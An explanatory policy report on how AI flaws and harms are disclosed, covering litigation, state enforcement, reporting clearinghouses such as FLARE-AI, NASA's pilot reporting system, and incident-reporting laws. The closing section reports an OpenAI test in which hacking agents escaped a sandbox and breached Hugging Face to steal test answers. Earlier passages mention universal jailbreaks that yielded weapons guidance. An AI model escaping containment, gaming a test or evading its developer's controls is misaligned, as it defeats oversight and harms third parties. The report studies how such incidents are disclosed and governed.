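Most of the dispute since then has been over evidence, and it supports the worry about repairs. OpenAI built a filter to block regurgitation, so ChatGPT's current behavior is weak evidence of what it did in 2023, and the publishers need old conversations. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million chat logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

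The two sides describe such filters differently. OpenAI had said publicly that it was working to drive regurgitation to zero, which is what someone who reports a flaw would hope for. The publishers allege that OpenAI added blocks and filters to stop them from collecting evidence, as Whitford (2026) reports in *OpenAI tried to thwart evidence collection in US suits, per unsealed claims*. The same filter could both reduce regurgitation and make evidence harder to collect.

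News Plaintiffs (2026), a group made up of the Times and four other sets of publishers, asked the court in July to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more into a form nobody could search. They also say OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already done so. According to their motion, soon after the suit began, OpenAI searched one set of logs for the examples the Times had attached to its complaint.

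If that is right, it supports both sides of the argument about silence. Had the Times shared the examples before suing, OpenAI could have investigated them, as it had promised to do, but it would also have learned which records mattered while it was still deleting conversations. OpenAI presents the dispute as one about privacy. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it says the Times at one point demanded 1.4 billion private conversations and wanted OpenAI to keep chats that users had chosen to delete. It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the paper's own use of OpenAI's models.

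Discovery has been slow and expensive. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences over these records. When OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million conversations, its software had made 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions. Most families, unlike a national newspaper, could not afford two years of this unless a law firm covered the cost.

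All the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that regurgitation is rare. In the 20 million conversations, its expert found 24 instances of ChatGPT repeating text from the publishers' articles word for word. The longest verbatim passages the brief mentions are 29 and 43 words. The publishers' own experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use, and got back parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. The publishers reply that deletions and substitutions skewed the sample of conversations, and they want Stein to stop OpenAI from relying on it. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their main brief, filed on October 23. On November 6 Stein allowed 56 briefs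 from outside groups. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) described the central question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, as undecided.

The Times could stay silent without endangering anyone, because a chatbot that reproduces old news stories does not injure readers. A lawyer who learns that a chatbot is encouraging children to hurt themselves has a harder choice, because staying silent could leave children in danger.

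### When telling first pays

Suppose a law firm represents people injured by the same chatbot and expects more such clients over the next few years. It has found a flaw in the chatbot that the developer doesn't know about. The table uses invented numbers to show the combined expected value of a typical future case to the client and the firm.

| What happens | Chance of winning | Average award | Expected value |
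|---|---|---|---|
| The firm stays silent until it files | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 |
| The firm tells first and the developer repairs the flaw | 25% | $2 million | $500,000 |
| The firm tells first and the developer ignores it | 38% | $2.5 million | $950,000 |

If the developer repairs the system after a warning, the law firm is less likely to win because it can no longer reproduce the behavior. Its later clients would mostly be people who were hurt before the repair but came forward afterwards. If the developer ignores the warning, later clients can prove that it knew of the danger before they were injured, and a jury may add punitive damages.

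Let *p* be the chance that the developer ignores the warning. Telling first is worth $950,000 × *p* + $500,000 × (1 − *p*). This exceeds $600,000 only if *p* is greater than 100,000/450,000, or about 22%.

The firm therefore gains from reporting first only when the developer is fairly likely to ignore the report. With a developer that ignores one report in ten, reporting first is worth $545,000, or $55,000 less than staying silent. On these numbers, a company that gets better at fixing reported problems will receive fewer reports from plaintiffs' lawyers.

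A bug bounty hardly changes the calculation. If the top reward is $7,500 and the developer pays it only for flaws it repairs, the break-even chance falls from about 22% to 21%. Even if a repair were certain, the reward would have to be more than $100,000 to make reporting worthwhile. The developer would also pay it only once, while the firm would lose money on every later case. But $7,500 is a good reason to report for a student or hobbyist who has no injury to sue over.

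The result depends heavily on how much evidence a repair destroys. If the firm has recorded the behavior well, a repair might reduce its chance of winning only to 29%, making the case worth $580,000. Telling the developer first would then be more profitable if the chance of being ignored were above about 5%. Good recordings could therefore make private reporting much more attractive to litigants, at far less cost to developers than six-figure bounties.

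Silence is more tempting for the firm than the example shows, because a repair would prevent injuries and leave the firm with fewer future clients. The third row of the table never applies to a family whose only injury has already happened, since no warning can now arrive before it. Telling the company first can only lower the value of that family's case. Many families would tell the company anyway, because they want to protect other children.

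### Action by the states

State attorneys general need surprise less than private plaintiffs do. Consumer protection laws usually let them demand documents and sworn answers before they sue, so they can secure evidence even if the company knows about the investigation. They also risk less by making their warnings public.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 companies about harmful chatbot conversations. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and Character.AI's parent. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists deaths cited in the letter, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The coalition asked the companies for safety testing, recall procedures and clear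 warnings to consumers, and asked them to commit to changes by January 16, 2026.

The letter reached the developers and the public at the same time. It also gave all 13 companies notice, including any that had never received a complaint about such a conversation, and a later plaintiff could cite it. But it was too general to work as a flaw report, because an engineer cannot reproduce a failure from a one-line description of a death. The deadline did not bind the signatories, and Kentucky, which had signed the letter, sued Character.AI on January 8, eight days before it. By May some companies had started to change their policies in case of an investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

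By mid-October 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14, and Iowa has also sued. Five of the eight had signed the letter. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about how thoroughly it tests the product. They also blame OpenAI for agents that broke into other companies' systems. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

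OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press points out that everything the states allege may have happened before then. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. A repair would not end the case, because the states can still seek penalties under a consumer protection law for what happened earlier, but it would weaken the argument for a court order to change the product.

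### Publishing first

Campaign groups can publish without an injured client, a lawyer or access to the company's records. They usually open accounts for invented children, talk to the chatbot and count the harmful replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this with ChatGPT in 2025, posing as 13-year-olds. It then sent the underlying model 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. That year, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative also spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI personas through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes.

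These tests are more useful than a single alarming screenshot because they count failures, which shows the company and the public how often a prompt goes wrong and lets others repeat the test after a repair. In October 2026 Common Sense Media said that some of the protections in the new ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. This finding came about a week before the suits of October 14 and is directly relevant to whether OpenAI's August changes had solved the problem.

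The testers choose the prompts, though, so their percentages do not show how often real children have such conversations. OpenAI could object, as it did to the Times, that normal people do not use its product that way. That objection is weaker for self-harm than for copyright, because a worried 13-year-old might well ask the testers' questions, and even a rare harmful answer is serious in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

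Publishing can also be a way to make money. In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical and in the home units that communicated with them. MedSec took the findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters without telling St. Jude. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, a bet that the price would fall, and agreed to give MedSec a share of the gains. It published a report on August 25, leaving out the details an attacker would need, and the shares closed about 5% lower that day. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, defended the decision by saying that St. Jude had a history of neglecting security and would probably have buried a private report.

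St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation. University of Michigan researchers found that some of the published evidence did not prove what Muddy Waters said it did. But in January 2017, about four and a half months after the report, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that an attacker could use flaws in the home units to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, released a fix. In August the FDA approved another update for about 465,000 pacemakers. The agency knew of no patient harmed by an attacker.

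The short sale gave the finders a way to get paid, and a company cannot easily ignore a fall in its share price. But the investors profited from alarm, whether or not anyone repaired the devices. Patients could do little with the warning because they could not remove their implants. Muddy Waters published a cardiologist's advice to unplug the home units, while the FDA told patients to keep using them because they let doctors check on the heart remotely. By contrast, a parent who reads that a companion app encourages self-harm can delete the app that evening. Short selling also requires a company with traded shares and a flaw serious enough to lower their price, and one chatbot's bad advice would rarely lower the share price of a company the size of Google.

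### The people who are not told

While a lawyer prepares a case without telling the developer about the flaw, other people keep using the chatbot. Preparation can take months; Megan Garcia's son died in February 2024, and she sued in October. If the developer would have fixed the flaw within weeks of a private report, reporting it would have prevented some of the injuries that happened in the meantime, and the people injured never agreed to the delay.

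Defenders of suing first can reply that a private report also leaves ordinary users uninformed. Under a 90-day embargo, users hear nothing for three months, and they may never hear anything if the developer fixes the flaw quietly. A court complaint is usually public from the day the plaintiff files it. Doe decided to act after learning about Garcia, and a private email to Character.AI would not have reached her. Defenders can also say that the developer could look for the problem in its own logs without being told, and that the prospect of damages protects more users in the long run than any one report.

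These replies are strongest when the developer already knows about the danger or has ignored earlier warnings. They are weak when the flaw is new to the developer and easy to repair. An embargo gives the developer time to work on a fix, while a lawyer who stays silent does nothing for users until the suit is filed. A lawyer can often avoid the choice by recording the behavior, having an independent expert run the same prompts, and then sending the developer a report with a demand to preserve its logs. In US courts, a company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a suit, so a letter that mentions one can help protect the evidence. The publishers' allegations against OpenAI suggest that nobody should rely on the letter alone.

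Lawyers normally have to keep what they learn from a client confidential, but the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, let them disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. A lawyer who believes that a chatbot is about to cause another child's death may therefore warn the company even if the client objects, though most states do not require the warning.

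## The case for an independent clearinghouse

A private report usually reaches one company and a lawsuit usually names one or two, so neither does much about a flaw that several developers' models share. An independent clearinghouse would send one report to every affected developer. Its supporters argue that people who find flaws could trust it because it would not own the model or earn anything from a lawsuit.

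Aviation has a case of a warning that reached too few people. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, as NASA's *ASRS* explains. *Safety through confidentiality*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that United had also told the federal regulator, which didn't know what to do with the information.

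AI developers have a similar problem with universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. A technique that works on one company's model may well work on another's. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. A finder who wants every affected company to know has to contact each one separately.

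Finders also have little power to make a company act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe their own experience of this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Publishing the jailbreak to put pressure on the company would have made it available to anyone who wanted such a weapon. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. These developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act.

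A clearinghouse could send a report to every affected company on the same day, set a deadline and publicly name the companies that missed it. A developer could still ignore the report but couldn't hide it from others.

### FLARE-AI

For ordinary software, CERT/CC coordinates reports among companies. The closest equivalent for AI is FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026. Before building it, they surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including developers' own systems, security organizations' systems and public databases.

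Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously. Nine offer a way to make the issue public, and 8 coordinate with other organizations. OpenAI's bug bounty form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Short forms are easier to complete but often leave out what an engineer needs. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and runs inside other companies' products, yet most forms collect only a model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which affects how urgently the recipient must act.

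Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. The FLARE-AI form therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows only those relevant to the case. Some security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their feedback led to an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the system. Academics pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one user but a lot across society, so the form has separate ratings for individual and societal harm. Thorn, a child-safety group, took part, but no organization of injured users or their families did.

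A person using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the normal process stops and the person sees guidance on which authorities to contact, because possessing the material even as evidence may be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, shown here with invented examples.

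| Already caused harm? | Useful to someone with bad intent? | Type of report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Real-world incident | A companion app encourages a child to self-harm, and the child does |
| Yes | Yes | Security incident | A stalker uses a prompt to get a stranger's address |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability | A researcher finds the same prompt before anyone misuses it |
| No | No | Hazard | A chatbot gives a tester the wrong dose of a medicine |

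The finished report is a file that other organizations' software can read. The person can download it without sending it to anyone, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the person's answers. If the report names a model, for instance, the suggestions include its developer, and reports of security flaws can also go to CERT/CC. Several organizations have committed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. It does not prepare the filings that particular regulators require.

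Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave reporting rates, the speed of sorting reports and coordination among recipients to future research. The test sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, but the testers were professionals whom the team had asked to file reports, so the sessions can't show whether a frightened parent would find the site or finish the form. FLARE-AI lists 15 reporting systems in one place, which should help people who reach it, but it also adds another site for people to find.

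### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organization that would vet researchers and assess their findings as well as forward reports. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets four companies' models to help with a biological weapon. The clearinghouse would first check the researcher's identity and set limits on what they could reveal. It would then grade the jailbreak on a scale created with the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether the models' answers were dangerous.

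Next, it would notify all four companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. It would also help the companies share defenses, for example by hosting data for training filters. After the embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and would receive a bounty paid by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

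Having a clearinghouse grade all reports by a common standard would address a conflict of interest. Developers now grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules, and a low grade makes a model look safer. One company may put a finding in its top category that another considers minor. Anthropic has published a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale could make grades more consistent, but companies would still apply it to their own products.

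Anthropic also offers some of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want through its channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can use the channel without signing an NDA, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. However, the channel pays nothing, covers only one kind of harm, and leaves the finder to contact the other developers.

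Notifying several companies at once makes the embargo harder to manage. If two of the four fix the flaw in a week and the others take six months, publishing early exposes the slower companies' models to attack. Waiting for all four lets the slowest company decide when the public finds out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for "reasonable time to fix" but do not give a number of days. The clearinghouse could partly avoid the problem by announcing on a fixed date which companies had not fixed the flaw, without publishing the prompt.

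The time-to-fix figures would also need independent testing. OpenAI's fix for the attack that Nasr and colleagues reported left the memorized data in the model. If a clearinghouse counted a fix like that as complete, companies would have a reason to make quick, narrow fixes. The clearinghouse would need to try variations of the original prompt before recording the problem as fixed.

The plan suits experts who find jailbreaks more than it suits people harmed by a chatbot. Identity checks make sense for someone handling weapons information, but a parent who has just found alarming messages on a child's phone would see the checks as another obstacle. A severity scale for weapons advice would also be no use in judging those messages.

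### NASA's system for pilots

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a program for reporting safety problems. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. The pilots' union said the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation but cannot punish pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

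Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it and keeps no copy. It then removes other identifying details and destroys the original. Airports in the public database often appear as "ZZZ".

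The promise to pilots has two parts, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Filing a report can also spare a pilot a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot:

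- broke the rule by accident, and the event involved no crime, aviation accident or lack of competence;
- has had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years;
- can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip is the proof. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

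People also report for reasons other than immunity. Linda Connell, who had just retired as director of ASRS, told AOPA in 2018 that about 42% of the reports involved no broken rules. In one case, pilots flying over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant that the FAA had approved. ASRS issued an alert, the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and the complaints declined.

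By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. ASRS can't order anyone to act on an alert. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one airport doesn't prove that the airport has become more dangerous.

Some researchers want to apply parts of this model to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators tend to politicize them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate bodies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports and provide for fair treatment of people who report, so a duty to report does not have to come with punishment for the person reporting.

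### When the reporter is a victim

Pilots often report their own mistakes, so a promise not to punish them is valuable. Jane Doe wanted to report a mistake she had not made, so a waiver of penalties would have given her nothing. An engineer at the developer who notices that a safeguard has failed, or a researcher who broke the terms of service to find a flaw, is in a position closer to the pilot's. But 42% of ASRS reports involve no broken rule, which suggests that people will report even when they don't need immunity, if they think someone will listen.

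The exclusion of accidents matters more. In aviation law, accidents include events that kill or seriously injure someone. NASA does not promise confidentiality for reports of them, and passes them to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with the names still on them. An AI clearinghouse that copied this rule would handle near misses but turn away the cases that brought Doe and Megan Garcia to the Senate. Aviation can exclude accidents because a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates them. An AI clearinghouse would need to work with a similar investigator or investigate serious injuries itself.

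Chatbot conversations are also harder to anonymize. A pilot's account of a confusing approach is still useful without the pilot's name or flight number, but a teenager's months of messages may contain identifying details throughout. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories to protect privacy. However, an entry such as "encouraged self-harm" would not help an engineer reproduce a failure that developed over hundreds of messages. A victim may also need the original conversation for a lawsuit, so destroying the only copy could seriously harm their case.

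Other parts of the reporting model would also work well for victims. A dated receipt from a neutral body would help a parent prove they had reported a danger. An analyst could phone the parent and draw out details the parent did not know were important. Sidhu and colleagues recommend numbering each initial report so people can add to it later, and letting them mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A parent could then report on the night they found the messages, without knowing which version of the AI model had produced them, and send the full conversation the following week.

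The best reason to copy ASRS is still the one that led to its creation, which is that a warning given to one company may not reach the others. If one companion app fails to respond safely when a child mentions suicide, its competitors should check their own apps, but the company that received the complaint is unlikely to tell them. A clearinghouse could warn them all, although it could not compensate the family.

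### Who would pay, and who would have to respond

NASA's system is cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, puts the cost of handling reports at about $3 million a year. NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports, so each would cost roughly $24.

An AI clearinghouse could receive many more reports than NASA does. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users filed one report a year, the clearinghouse would receive 700,000 a year. At NASA's average cost per report, handling them would cost about $17 million. The real cost could well be higher. Airlines forward about 85% of NASA's aviation reports electronically from their own reporting programs, and only about 7% of all reports end up in the public database. Few AI users have an employer to collect their reports, and analysts would need time to read long conversations.

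The choice of funder could also affect trust. The FAA pays for most of ASRS but never learns the names of the people who file ordinary reports, so its funding has not deterred pilots from reporting. But the FAA also controls the budget, and Connell said that funding had stayed flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties but do not say who would pay the staff. A developer that disliked its published time-to-fix figures could stop participating. A levy on every large developer would be harder to avoid but would require a law.

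ASRS also has an advantage that an AI clearinghouse might lack. It sends many of its alerts to the FAA, which can redraw a chart, change a procedure or order an airline to act. FLARE-AI sends reports mainly to organizations that don't have to act on them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that it depends on developers choosing to engage.

Publicity can put pressure on companies that don't cooperate. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, a clearinghouse could publish the full report. If a prompt unlocks weapons advice, it could announce only that a named company had left a serious jailbreak unfixed for, say, 120 days. A company might tolerate that publicity, so supporters of compulsory reporting want legal enforcement.

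### Whether plaintiffs could obtain the reports

A clearinghouse that keeps reports would hold evidence that plaintiffs want. US courts can order an organization to hand over relevant documents even if it is not a party to the case, and a promise of confidentiality is not enough to prevent this.

After a Comair plane crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, passengers' families and other plaintiffs sought reports that Comair employees had filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Unlike ASRS, this program lets workers report to their own airline, which shares the information with the FAA. Comair argued that the reports should be privileged, meaning exempt from disclosure in court, and warned that otherwise the program would "wither and die". Southwest Airlines, a pilots' union and the FAA supported Comair's position, according to Claims Journal (2008).

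Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that Comair lost because federal law restricted the public release of ASAP reports but created no privilege against plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could therefore obtain the reports under a confidentiality order. The court said that if this endangered air safety, Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules.

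The program continued after the ruling, and in 2025 NASA expected airlines to forward about 107,000 reports from their own systems. The ruling may still have had an effect, since employees may have left out details that could hurt them or their airline. But the volume of reports suggests that a reporting system can survive without complete protection from plaintiffs.

Congress has given some medical reports much stronger protection. The U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* exempts "patient safety work product" from subpoenas and discovery, with some exceptions. This category includes material that hospitals prepare for outside safety organizations. *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc* shows how the exemption can hurt a plaintiff. A doctor suing two former employers for discrimination persuaded a trial court to order them to hand over their quality files and referral logs.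 An appeals court ruled for the employers because the trial court had wrongly required them to show that they kept the documents solely for reporting to a safety organization.

A similar law for AI might make developers more willing to participate, but it could deprive victims of important evidence. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI relies partly on a user's email to the company's help center in March 2025. If that user had reported through a clearinghouse instead, and the privilege had covered the developer's copy, the state might have been unable to use the warning. A narrower law could protect reporters' identities and the clearinghouse's own analysis while still letting plaintiffs prove what the developer received and when.

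FLARE-AI avoids part of the problem by not storing reports centrally. Its operators have no archive for a lawyer to subpoena or a hacker to steal, and the person who writes a report controls where it goes. But every recipient has a copy, and a plaintiff can ask for the developer's copy in discovery, so a company that worries about creating evidence has as much reason to avoid FLARE-AI reports as any others.

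FLARE-AI also cannot do much of a clearinghouse's work because it does not store reports. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, describes the hub proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* as a central place to collect and analyze flaws. FLARE-AI cannot detect that 50 parents have complained about the same app, remind a developer that its deadline has passed or calculate how long repairs take. The databases and coordinators that receive the reports could do some of this, but only for the reports people choose to send them.

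A clearinghouse could do most of these jobs with a short record of each report: the date, the model, the type of harm, the companies it notified and their responses. It could delete the conversation and the prompt soon after the developer fixes the problem. A plaintiff could subpoena the record to learn when a developer received a warning, but would not find another family's messages in it.

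## The case for reporting to government

A reporting law requires a developer that learns of a serious incident to tell a public authority, whether it learned from a parent's email, a bounty report, a lawsuit or its own logs. A clearinghouse can warn other companies about a flaw, but it can't make a developer disclose an incident that nobody else knows about. Under a reporting law, the authority would hear of an incident even if the finder had agreed to stay silent in return for a bounty or had settled a lawsuit on confidential terms. The public's safety would then depend less on whether the finder wanted money, credit or a legal precedent.

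However, a developer can't report behavior it doesn't know about. If a law firm says nothing while it prepares a case, the authority may not learn of the behavior either, unless it also accepts reports from the public. Evidence from other industries suggests that it should accept them. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which staff reports were the most useful for identifying new incidents, but reports from patients and their families also helped. They also cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, in which most reports came through one central system, but air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%.

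### What the laws require

Three US states have passed laws that require developers to report incidents involving the most advanced AI models. California's came first, and the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

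- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

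A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The table compares the state laws with Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act.

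| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can the public file one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
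| Illinois's SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York | State emergency agency and attorney general | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2, 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including a single death | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | No, but anyone can complain that a company has broken the act |

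All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Very few people are allowed to read the reports. The states exempt the reports from public records requests, although officials can pass them to other parts of government. CalMatters (2025) points out that even California's legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The public will have only anonymized annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim, or the state to warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

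The states also treat reports from the public as less important. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for a failure to report, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) raise that to $3 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the system, so the agencies will not depend on voluntary contributions, as an industry-funded clearinghouse might.

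The EU's AI Act covers less extreme harm. A serious incident under the Act can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. But Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists its aims as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

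Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to until they take effect. Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when lawmakers provisionally agreed on the change.

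Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty, already in force, could cover a death in Europe after conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which would probably fall outside Article 73.

### The Hugging Face breach

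On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected a significant breach of its systems. It said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

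The public therefore heard from the victim five days before it heard from the developer. Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI's public account left questions open, including how quickly the company alerted those affected.

Only California's law was in force at the time, but Arnold and Llerena's analysis applies to all three states because the definitions match. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and the breach injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it met every part of the deception category.

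The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks like deception, but they may have just used every means available to solve the task. It was unclear from public accounts whether they tried to hide their actions, and there is no settled way to tell what an AI agent intends.

The law also excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit. The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

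They consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest part to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, and they see this incident as far from one that kills dozens of people. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI.

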